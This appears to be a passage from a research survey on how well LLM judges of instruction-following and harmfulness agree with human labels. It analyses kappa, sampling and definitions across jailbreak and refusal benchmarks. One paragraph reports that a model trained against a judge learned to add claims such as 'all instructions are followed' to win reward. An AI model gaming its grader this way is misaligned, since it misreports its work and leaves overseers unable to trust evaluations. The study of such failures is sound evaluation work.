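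The researchers next ran four judges built on ChatGPT over the candidate pairs, in both orders, and threw out any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. To measure human agreement, they gave 80 pairs to authors who had not worked on the labels.

| Rater | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors, agreement with each other | 90% (18 of 20) | 95% (57 of 60) |
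| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, with general rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4, with rules, reasoning first | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and its own answer for reference | 96.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-4's lead on the natural pairs means little, because one more disagreement between the authors would have moved the human figure by five points. The gap on the adversarial pairs is real and probably a little wider than it looks, because the human row shows how often two people agreed, while the other rows show accuracy against the answer key. Two people who agree 95% of the time would each be right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

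Adding general rules to the prompt, including one to give priority to honest execution of the instruction, raised GPT-4's adversarial score by almost eight points. This suggests that in some of these pairs GPT-4 could detect the deviation but had not treated it as decisive. When GPT-4 was also asked to reason before its verdict, the score fell. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning often favored the superficially better output even more strongly.

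Weaker judges did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. For ChatGPT, this was partly because the researchers had kept the pairs it had misjudged. The result for reward models is more informative. They score answers during another model's training, and developers usually train them on people's preferences. One trained this way chose the right output in 70% of natural pairs but only 38% of adversarial ones, so training on preferences had not taught it to check whether an output followed the instruction.

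Newer judges have closed much of the gap. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash got 88.7% of the adversarial pairs right and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88.1%.

### How IF-RewardBench works

LLMBar uses short instructions, each with a pair of outputs, one of which is clearly wrong. Wen and colleagues wanted a test closer to how developers use judges in training, where a judge has to rank several similar responses to a long instruction. They collected 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, from 14 existing test sets and a chat service. The instructions include 393 single messages, 202 conversations in which earlier constraints still apply, and 247 with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over the user's.

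Sixteen models generated the 6,011 responses. All responses to a given instruction come from the same model, so they differ less in style and general quality than responses from different models would.

IF-RewardBench has a checklist of constraints for every instruction, which a language model usually drafted and people corrected. It has a label for each requirement instead of one for the whole response, as does *RubricEval* (2026), a test with 3,486 items. Existing scripts checked the constraints that a program could verify, as in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). For the other constraints, two annotators judged each response independently, and a third person examined every disagreement and about a third of the remaining responses.

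The researchers then turned these labels into preferences. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets, and at least one more. For example, the phishing email described earlier had four constraints. If one draft breaks only the word limit and another breaks only the ban on a certain word, each meets three of the four constraints, and neither counts as better. A third draft that breaks both rules counts as worse than either. With this method, the researchers didn't have to decide how many small failures equal a large one.

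Finally, two annotators reviewed each preference, and the researchers kept only the 71.2% that both accepted. They told annotators to remove, among others, pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly, and pairs in which the supposedly worse one was better written. The remaining 9,145 preferences are therefore unusually clear, and ambiguity is unlikely to explain a judge's errors on them. In ordinary use, a judge would also have to compare pairs like the discarded ones, on which people would agree less.

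The labels for single constraints were less certain at first. The two annotators agreed on 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. The paper reports a kappa of 0.87 from a later check, but in that round the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and reasons. The published figures also imply that the share of labels marked "followed" fell from about 86% in the first round to 74% in the later check. With the later share, the first round's 92% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79, so the change in label mix accounts for more than half of the apparent improvement.

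### The gap between the best judges and people

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. When a judge uses a checklist, a response's score is the share of constraints that the judge marks as met. Without a checklist, the judge compares every pair of responses as a whole, and the researchers turn its choices into a ranking.

Kendall's coefficient measures how well the rankings match the human preferences. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. For a judge that never ties two responses, a coefficient of 0.609 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.755 means about 88%. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one label, and is the same as the per-label agreement described earlier. The table shows only some of the judges.

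| Rater | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
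| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

The high scores that every judge gets on followed constraints show very little, because annotators marked 74.6% of constraints as followed. A judge that always answered "followed" would score about 0.85, the same as Qwen-3-32B. The scores for violations distinguish the judges much better. Even the best judge misses violations or reports false ones more often than people do, though people also make many mistakes on this label.

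Gemini-3-Pro trails people by 0.06 on detecting violations and by 0.15 on ranking responses. Small errors on single constraints can make a ranking much less accurate, because one missed violation is enough to make a worse response tie with a better one.

The human score of 0.755 is a demanding comparison because it reflects the work of a small team, while each judge answered once. New annotators followed the original procedure, with two people on each response and a third to settle differences. Combining answers also helped GLM-4.6, whose ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484 when the researchers took the majority of seven answers for each judgment. A single annotator would probably score below 0.755, and Gemini-3-Pro may be closer to one person than to the team.

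### What a checklist adds

On average, every general model ranked responses better with a checklist, but the benefit depends on the type of instruction, as the ranking scores for two of the judges show.

| Judge and method | Single message | Conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, checklist | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, overall comparison | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
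| DeepSeek-V3.2, checklist | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, overall comparison | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |

Both judges did slightly better without the checklist on single messages. The checklist's advantage comes from conversations and system prompts, where the constraints are harder to find and the judge may fail to identify which still apply.

Part of the effect with system prompts comes from a test that supplies about a fifth of those instructions, in which the system prompt and the user often ask for incompatible things. In overall comparisons on this subset, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474 and GLM-4.6 −0.568, so they usually preferred the response that annotators had marked as worse. Wen and colleagues found that judges tend to favor the user's instruction when the system prompt should take priority. These judges are applying the wrong order of priority rather than overlooking a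 constraint. If the subset makes up a fifth of the system-prompt score, DeepSeek-V3.2 would score about 0.38 without it, not far below its 0.415 with a checklist. A checklist probably helps here because the people who corrected it had already decided which instruction takes priority.

The advantage of a checklist disappeared in a more practical test. Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from a chat service, generated eight responses to each, and had judges pick the best. People then measured how many constraints the chosen response met. For eight of the 12 general models used as judges, overall comparison picked better responses than the checklist did. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the responses chosen by overall comparison met 85.7% of constraints, and those chosen by checklist met 83.8%. The differences are small and may be due to ties. When several responses got the same checklist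 score, the researchers averaged their quality, whereas a judge that compares responses directly can still choose between them.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) compares judges with each other, not with people. In all 171 pairs of judges, agreement was higher on separate attributes of a response than on overall preference when the researchers counted only stable verdicts. When each judge read the responses once, the two rates were almost identical, at 76.5% and 76.7%. Breaking a judgment into parts may therefore do little to improve agreement unless researchers also filter out unstable verdicts.

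### Which constraints judges get wrong

Wen and colleagues also broke down the results by type of constraint, using a correlation measure that suits unevenly distributed labels better than raw accuracy. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a number of items or a required layout, and worst on style and "situation" constraints, the latter of which require understanding social context.

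The gap between judges and people was also widest for style and situation. The annotators had all passed an exam and a tutorial, so they may have shared conventions for borderline cases that no prompt gave the judges. This could explain why people struggled less than the judges, even if these constraints are too vague to have a right answer. Macocco and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their judge accepted a definition as an answer to "Explain a belief" and the human raters did not. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes or no may be the wrong scale for constraints like style and situation.

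Separate requirements were also easier for judges to check than a chain in which each step builds on the last, or a condition that decides which requirement applies. Judges' scores fell as instructions gained constraints and as conversations grew past three turns. Switching off GLM-4.6's reasoning mode lowered its ranking score with a checklist from 0.422 to 0.284, whereas reasoning had not helped GPT-4 in the LLMBar experiments. One difference is that a checklist directs the reasoning to a definite requirement, while GPT-4 had to identify what mattered in each pair of responses. GLM-4.6 is also a much newer model, trained to reason at length.

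### When people write the judge's questions

Some of the highest agreement figures come from tests in which people have already done the hardest part of the judging. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations in which the last request depends on something said earlier. In one, a user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. For each conversation, a person wrote one yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the final response alone, in this case whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

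With these questions, the GPT-4o judge agreed with human raters on 94% of responses. When given the whole conversation and general criteria for passing or failing instead, it agreed on only 37%. GPT-4o passed only about 13% of the conversations when it was the model being tested, so it was far more reliable at checking a requirement than at recognizing that it existed.

Two features of the test push the 94% up. The researchers left out conversations whose question was too hard for the judges of the time. Most responses also failed, with an average pass rate of about 23% across the six models, so a judge that failed everything would agree with people about 77% of the time. Even so, the figures imply a kappa of about 0.83, which is good agreement. The unaided judge agreed with people only 37% of the time, well below that 77%, so it must have passed most of the responses that people failed.

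Other studies with separate written criteria report similar results. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, six judges reached kappas between 0.765 and 0.873 against 1,712 human labels, and o4-mini had the highest. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check constraints on meaning and on business or legal content. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.82, lower than the 0.94 agreement between the two human experts.

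In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found a larger shortfall in agreement with human labels on harder material. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts and up to 20 criteria for each, keeping only prompts on which a model had failed. One set of criteria requires a list of hikes to have headers in bold, italics and underline, and an annotator failed a response whose headers were only bold. On a related set of human-labeled responses, o3-mini, the judge the researchers chose, had an F1 score of 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 with prompting alone and 0.728 after training on expert verdicts. The improvement suggests that at least some of the original disagreement arose because the model lacked information about how the experts applied the criteria.

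He and colleagues pass a response only if it meets every criterion, so errors on single criteria matter more under their scoring rule. If a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its mistakes are independent, it marks all seven criteria correctly for only about 70% of responses. Some of those mistakes don't change the overall result, because a response that fails two criteria still fails if the judge notices just one.

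A judge that agrees with people on ordinary responses may still be unreliable once a model trains against it. When He and colleagues trained a model using a judge's verdicts as the reward, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded them. They stopped this by adding two criteria, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off early.

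### Why older tests look nearly solved

The same judge can score much higher on one test than on another. Gemini-3-Flash scored 88.7% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, equivalent to a Kendall's coefficient of 0.77, but its coefficient on IF-RewardBench without a checklist was 0.513. Wen and colleagues also computed pairwise accuracy on several tests, and the judges' average was lowest on IF-RewardBench, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference.

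LLMBar has also become much less useful for distinguishing between good judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small Skywork reward model both score 88.1% on its adversarial pairs, but they score 0.288 and 0.133 on IF-RewardBench. A judge can do well on LLMBar by recognizing that an output answers the wrong question. On IF-RewardBench, both responses usually attempt the right task and may differ by one missed requirement out of five.

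MT-Bench also leaves little room to measure improvement in judges, because two people agree on only 81% of its pairs even when ties are excluded. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human annotators were inconsistent, especially on harder questions, and sometimes preferred one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Clearer labels leave more room to measure improvement and make a judge's own mistakes easier to identify.

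Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, probably because those responses were better and more alike. The same judge can therefore agree less with people as the models it grades improve.

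## Judges of harmfulness and refusal tested against human labels

Studies that test harmfulness judges against people define the harm label in different ways. The label may record whether the model refused, whether it complied with a harmful request, or whether its response would help anyone do harm. A judge can agree closely with people on one of these labels and poorly on another.

### Refusal, compliance and usable harm

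HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two test sets of harmful requests from 2024, each come with a grader. According to Zhou and colleagues, HarmBench's is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned to grade, and JailbreakBench's is a Llama 3 70B model that its developers chose by comparison with human preferences. Both models are now old, and recent studies often use a newer judge with a new prompt and a new definition of the label.

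*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,389 conversations meant to draw harmful output from a model. The prompt for its GPT judge requires that a response both satisfy the request and be harmful. Vague or very short attempts do not count, nor do responses that merely discuss the request. A warning does not excuse an otherwise complete answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained small models on a larger model's refusals and had GPT-4o grade the results. They defined a response as safe if it contains nothing unsafe or refuses, and as unsafe if it contains something unsafe or "directly responds to the unsafe query".

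*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores responses from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request.

The phishing request from the start of the report shows how much these definitions differ. The table lists verdicts on four possible replies, based on the wording of each definition and not on any judge's output.

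| Reply | Zhou: unsafe compliance | Song: successful attack | Zhang | Mondal: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence that declines | No | No | Safe | 1 |
| Notice warning customers about such emails | No | No | Safe or unsafe | 1 or 2 |
| Clumsy email that would fool nobody | No | No | Unsafe | 3 or 4 |
| Convincing email | Yes | Yes | Unsafe | 5 |

The definitions agree on the first and last replies but differ on the two in the middle. A sample made up of flat refusals and complete instructions would therefore produce high agreement between the judge and the human raters even if they used different definitions.

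Such in-between replies can be common. Zhou and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled refusal and unsafe compliance separately, so their figures show how many responses were neither. The table covers 370 responses from each model to harmful requests that the researchers had rephrased as indirect or hypothetical questions.

| Model | Refused | Unsafe | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
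| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 10.8% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |

Counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would give an attack success rate of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 7%. On the original, direct wording of the same requests, at least 14% of its responses were neither refusals nor unsafe, compared with 3% to 5% for the other four models. Counting refusals would therefore have worked fairly well for GPT-4o but badly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe may be unfinished, because the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

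A response can also refuse a request and still contain harmful material. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When one model was asked how to poison someone's food, its reasoning covered types of poison and ways to avoid detection, but its answer was a refusal. A judge that reads only the answer will record a refusal, while a person who also reads the reasoning may record harm. Comparing their labels would count this as a disagreement, even though neither made a mistake.

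### Whether refusal is the easier label

Refusals are usually explicit, while recognizing that a response could be used to cause harm can take knowledge of chemistry, law or computer security, so one would expect judges and people to agree more on refusal than on harmfulness. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Claude's labels with those of one human annotator, who did not see Claude's.

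| Language of the response | Responses | Kappa, refusal | Kappa, unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 55 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 55 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All | 185 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Refusal has the higher kappa in every row, though never by much. If each label applied to about half the responses, the overall gap of 0.05 would equal a difference of about five responses out of 185.

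The comparison between Claude and GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern, with a kappa of 0.65 for refusal, slightly below the 0.67 for unsafe compliance. Raw disagreement was probably much larger for refusal. Across the whole study, Claude labeled 75% to 82% of responses as refusals, depending on how the requests were worded. If both judges used the label about that often in the sample, a kappa of 0.65 means they disagreed on roughly 26 to 33 of the 250 responses, compared with 12 for unsafe compliance.

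The definition of refusal may explain this, because it includes deflecting. When a model responds to a harmful question with general background but leaves out the dangerous part, the response is arguably both a deflection and an answer. It is easy to classify as not operationally useful, so the two judges agree on the harm label but disagree on refusal. The human check included extra unsafe responses, which reduces the share of these borderline cases and could be why refusal looked easier to judge there.

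Refusal is easier to label than harmfulness when responses are either plain refusals or plain answers, but it can be harder when models often give partial answers. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing one judge with one person and one other judge.

Refusal is the most important label for harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer, and researchers use it to find models that refuse too much. Even a judge that agrees closely with people on harm could confuse cautious answers with refusals, which would make a model look overcautious on XSTest and safe on HarmBench.

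Agreement on unsafe compliance fell from a kappa of 0.92 in English to 0.82 and 0.81 in other languages, although Zhou and colleagues also conclude that agreement does not fall outside English. The samples are too small to show whether language has no effect or a fairly serious one. With balanced labels, a kappa of about 0.81 on 55 responses corresponds to five disagreements, and three fewer would have matched the English figure.

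### What small and enriched samples can show

Between 8% and 13% of responses in Zhou and colleagues' study were unsafe, so a random sample of 185 would have contained only about 15 to 24 unsafe responses, too few to test the harm label well. Adding more unsafe responses makes sense, but how researchers find them affects what the result means.

Until people label the responses by hand, the judge is usually the only guide to which ones are unsafe. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses as harmful. People would confirm 90 of these and find another 30 harmful responses among the 900 that the judge cleared, so the judge has caught 90 of 120, or 75%. If researchers check all 100 flagged responses but only one in ten of the others, their sample of 190 will contain about three of the 30 missed responses.

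| | All 1,000 responses | Enriched sample of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 90 of 120 (75%) | 90 of 93 (97%) |
| Flags that people confirm | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The enriched sample accurately shows how often the judge's flags are correct, but it greatly understates the share of harmful responses the judge misses. Researchers can correct for this by giving each response the judge cleared ten times the weight. Zhou and colleagues presumably used Claude's labels to find their extra unsafe responses. If so, their 0.86 is good evidence that a person would accept most of Claude's flags, but weaker evidence that Claude rarely overlooks harm.

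Li and colleagues got more out of a small set of 80 samples by having three people score each one on 20 safety principles, such as privacy, child safety and legal compliance. Scores ran from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (severe violation). The judge's score was the average of scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They report that the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, whether measured by correlation, identical scores or agreement on a safe-or-unsafe label.

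This produces 1,600 scores, but they are not independent tests, because most of the principles have nothing to do with any given response. A request for malware, for example, will rarely raise a question of environmental safety, so every rater can easily give that principle a 1. If two of the 20 principles are relevant to each response, raters who agree on the other 18 will agree at least 90% of the time, even if they never agree on the relevant two. This affects the human figures as much as the judge's, so the comparison between them is still fair in that respect. It is less fair in another way, because the judge's score is an average of two scores and each person's is a single score.

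Agreement on single principles is also weak evidence of agreement on whole responses. Li and colleagues score each response on 20 principles and treat it as a high-severity failure if any score reaches 4. A judge that wrongly gave a 4 or higher only 1% of the time would look 99% accurate on single principles, but it would wrongly flag 18% of harmless responses if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a check on whole responses would measure it directly.

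Even without these complications, a sample of 80 responses leaves a wide margin of error. If a judge agrees with people on 72 of them, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 95%. That is enough to identify a nearly useless judge, but not to tell a good judge from a very good one or to measure how well the judge does on a type of harm that appears only a few times.

### Grades and yes-or-no labels

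Mondal and colleagues took 100 responses in each of four languages and had two native speakers label each one, using the same policy and 1-to-5 scale as the judge. They computed kappa on the five grades and again after merging grades 1 and 2 into "safe" and grades 3 to 5 into "unsafe". The last two columns give the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacked model produced harmful output, as judged by the people and by Gemini.

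| Language | Kappa, five grades | Kappa, safe or unsafe | Success rate, people | Success rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49% | 54% |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 | 80% | 88% |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 | 68% | 72% |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 | 71% | 78% |

(For Bengali, the paper's text gives a safe-or-unsafe kappa of 0.84 instead of 0.89.)

The researchers take the higher agreement on two labels as support for using the judge in place of people. Part of the improvement comes from merging the grades. Unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and after merging, a 4 against a 5 no longer counts as a disagreement. Merging is reasonable if users only need to know whether a response was safe, but the two-label figure doesn't measure whether the judge can tell a bad response from a worse one.

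Most responses were also clear-cut by Gemini's own scores. The line between safe and unsafe falls between 2 and 3, and across the benchmark Gemini gave those two scores to only about 16% of responses on average. It scored the rest as clear refusals or clear violations, so few responses were close enough to the line that a judge and a person might classify them differently.

A more serious problem is that the study checks agreement at one cut-off and reports attack success at another. A score of 3 or more counts as unsafe in the agreement check, but only a 4 or a 5 counts as a successful attack. In Punjabi, the judge and people agreed on every response at the first cut-off, giving a perfect kappa, but at the second the judge counted 72 successful attacks and people counted 68. If both results come from the same 100 responses, as the descriptions suggest, the judge gave a 4 or a 5 to at least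 four responses that people scored 3. Perfect agreement at the first cut-off therefore doesn't rule out errors at the second. In all four languages, the attack success rate was higher when based on the judge's scores than on people's.

The prompts in these four languages are machine translations of requests first written in English, so the harms are mostly ones that people would recognize anywhere. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts from scratch. The writers marked 34% of the 7,419 prompts as "local", meaning that a reader needs cultural or historical background to understand the harm. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated, and only readers who know that the education system has left this indigenous group out will understand its full harm. A judge could do very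 well on translated requests about fraud and malware and still miss harm of this kind.

### Why matching totals are not agreement

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 300 responses, ten from each of three models in each of ten languages. They report the totals and describe the agreement as high, with a discrepancy of 4.6%.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People | 164 | 136 |
| GPT-4o | 150 | 150 |

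The 4.6% is the difference between the two totals, 14 responses out of 300. GPT-4o and people disagreed on at least that many responses, but the same totals are possible with far more disagreement. If GPT-4o flagged all 136 responses that people called unsafe and 14 others, the two disagreed on 14 responses and kappa is 0.91. If it instead flagged 150 of the 164 responses that people called safe and none of the others, they disagreed on 286 responses and kappa is −0.91. A judge that flipped a coin for each response would also be expected to flag 150, and it would agree with people about half the time.

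These totals can't distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. It's implausible that GPT-4o got nearly everything backwards, but quite plausible that it is a mediocre judge. If it had missed 30 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 44 safe ones, the table would look the same, but agreement would be 75% and kappa 0.51.

Comparing totals only shows whether the judge's overall rate of unsafe responses is about right. This is still of some use to Zhang and colleagues, who mainly report such rates. But missed harm and false positives may cancel out in the pooled sample and not within each model or language. In a study that compares models before and after training, this could create an apparent difference where none exists.

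Their check has two other weaknesses. For the less widely spoken languages, people labeled Google translations of the responses, which may have lost or changed some content. GPT-4o could also label incoherent or irrelevant responses "invalid", but the comparison has no column for that label. A second comparison, between GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3,150 responses, again reports how far the totals for each label differ. Publishing the four counts behind a comparison (both unsafe, both safe, and the two kinds of disagreement) would take no extra labeling.

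### A judge that seems to fail on some models and not others

The human check by Song and colleagues is the least reassuring of the recent ones. They compared two judges, Llama Guard and a small GPT model, with human labels on responses from five models. The GPT model is called GPT-4o-mini in the paper's description of the experiments but GPT-4.1-mini in its table of human results. Song and colleagues do not state how many people labeled the responses or how many responses there were. The counts below assume 149 responses per model, which fits the published rates. "Caught" means that the judge flagged a response that people called harmful.

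| Tested model | Llama Guard: caught | False positives | Kappa | GPT judge: caught | False positives | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 109 of 134 | 9 of 15 | 0.15 | 5 of 134 | 0 of 15 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 114 of 140 | 5 of 9 | 0.12 | 13 of 140 | 1 of 9 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 of 108 | 1 of 41 | 0.83 | 28 of 108 | 1 of 41 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79 of 104 | 8 of 45 | 0.53 | 93 of 104 | 6 of 45 | 0.74 |
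| GPT-4.1-mini | 107 of 138 | 0 of 11 | 0.34 | 127 of 138 | 2 of 11 | 0.54 |

People labeled between 70% and 94% of the responses harmful. Harmful responses are usually the minority, but a large majority of them distorts kappa just as a small minority does. Llama Guard did slightly better on GPT-4.1-mini's responses than on Gemini's, catching a larger share of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones, yet its kappa was lower for GPT-4.1-mini (0.34) than for Gemini (0.53). Song and colleagues write that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe, but its highest false positive rate, 60%, is based on only 15 harmless responses.

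The GPT judge's results are harder to dismiss. It caught about nine in ten harmful responses from Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini but only 4% of those from DeepSeek, 9% of those from Qwen and 26% of those from Llama. One explanation is that the last three are small open models, whose harmful answers may be vague or incomplete, and the judge's prompt excludes vague answers. If the human raters asked only whether a response contained something harmful, they would disagree with the judge on these models, but about compliance and usefulness rather than whether the content was dangerous.

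But the judge's verdicts on the full benchmark do not fit this explanation.

| Tested model | Flagged by GPT judge, human-checked sample | Flagged by GPT judge, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87% | 80% |

The gaps in the first three rows would be far too large for chance if the sample were random and the judge the same. Llama Guard's rates in the sample stay within ten percentage points of its rates on the full benchmark for all five models, so something about the GPT judge's labels for the three open models differs between the two tests. The researchers may have switched from one GPT model to the other, as the two names suggest, or made an error when matching labels to responses. Until the cause is known, the kappas near zero show that something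 went wrong in this comparison, but not that small GPT models can't recognize harmful answers from DeepSeek.

Song and colleagues also ran two newer safety models, both from 2025, on the full benchmark. For DeepSeek's responses, the attack success rate was 74% when judged by Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and 44% when judged by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The researchers had no human labels for this test, so the results do not show which labels are right.

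Agreement also varies with the type of harm. For DeepSeek's responses, agreement between Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge was 91% on financial theft and other economic crimes, but 22% on unlicensed advice about legal or governmental matters. GPT-4 and the DICES raters also disagreed most often about advice.

### Ranking harmful outputs

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, tested whether three judges from 2024 could tell which of several harmful responses was the worst, a question the yes-or-no studies leave open. They took prompts from a data set of conversations with harmful content and gave each one to three small models. Seventeen pairs of graduate students then ranked the three responses from 1 (least harmful) to 3, or gave a 0 to any harmless response. Each pair agreed on a single ranking, which left 984 prompts with usable labels.

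Atil and colleagues used rank-biased overlap instead of kappa or correlation because a rank of 1 means something different when the other responses are harmless. Rank-biased overlap compares the top item in two rankings, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and averages the overlaps. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Two expert raters also ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts, five from each pair of students.

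| Rater | Overlap with students, all prompts | Overlap with students, 85 prompts | Overlap with experts, 85 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Experts | – | 0.66 | – |

Atil and colleagues call this low to moderate agreement and conclude that the judges are not on a par with people, but both claims are less clear than they sound. Rank-biased overlap has no correction for chance. If two people ranked three harmful responses at random and each position counted equally, their average overlap would be 0.67. Zeros shorten the rankings and lower this figure, so the chance level varies from prompt to prompt, and 0.60 is hard to interpret on its own.

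Comparing raters with each other is more informative. On the 85 prompts, Claude's overlap with the students was 0.67 and the experts' was 0.66, although the paper's text says the students were closer to the experts than to any of the models. The other two judges overlapped less with the students, and all three judges overlapped less with the experts than the students did. Asking the judges to reason first raised or lowered their overlap with the students by no more than 0.02.

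The judges agreed with one another more than with people, with overlaps of 0.70 to 0.79 across all prompts. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore not a safe substitute for human labels, because the models may share a view of harm that people do not hold.

Ranking also made the students' task harder. They could not call two harmful responses equally bad, so they had to choose an order even when they saw no real difference. Many of the responses were repetitive or nonsensical, so some of those choices must have been arbitrary, and a judge can't be expected to reproduce them.

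The judges called fewer responses harmful than the students did. The gap was narrowest for MPT, one of the small models, where the students called 61% of responses harmful and Claude called 56% harmful. In the studies by Mondal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the judge flagged more responses than people did. Harm judges therefore have no constant bias that researchers could measure once and correct for in every study.

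One disagreement again concerned usable harm. For a prompt about how to rob someone, Llama gave the worst rank to a response that described only the setting for a robbery, while the students and the other two judges gave it to a different response. Atil and colleagues point out that Llama overlooked more pertinent details, such as how to approach the victim.

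## Experiments that change wording but not substance

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers change one surface feature of a response, such as its tone or length, and keep the content the same. They then have the judge grade both versions and count how often its verdict changes. The correct verdict is the same for both versions, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which.

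Such an experiment fails if the edit changes the content, which is a particular risk when another model does the rewriting. Judges also sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so researchers have to measure this noise before they can attribute a changed verdict to the edit. A stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since a judge that called every response safe would pass all of these tests.

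### Position

Swapping the order of the two responses in a pair is the cleanest edit, because their wording stays the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports this test on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama 3 8B's two verdicts conflicted on 76% of pairs, Qwen 3 4B's on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on 25%. Random verdicts would conflict on about half of the pairs, so Llama 3 8B must often have chosen by position rather than content.

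Some newer judges also give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) covers three judges that compared machine-written summaries from the SummEval data set. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and they were more evenly split.

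A model's position bias can also change direction from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in 273 of its 329 order-dependent cases, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Earlier work that *DIAL* (2026) summarizes found that the effect of order depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers therefore can't use a single measurement of a judge's position bias to correct its results on every task.

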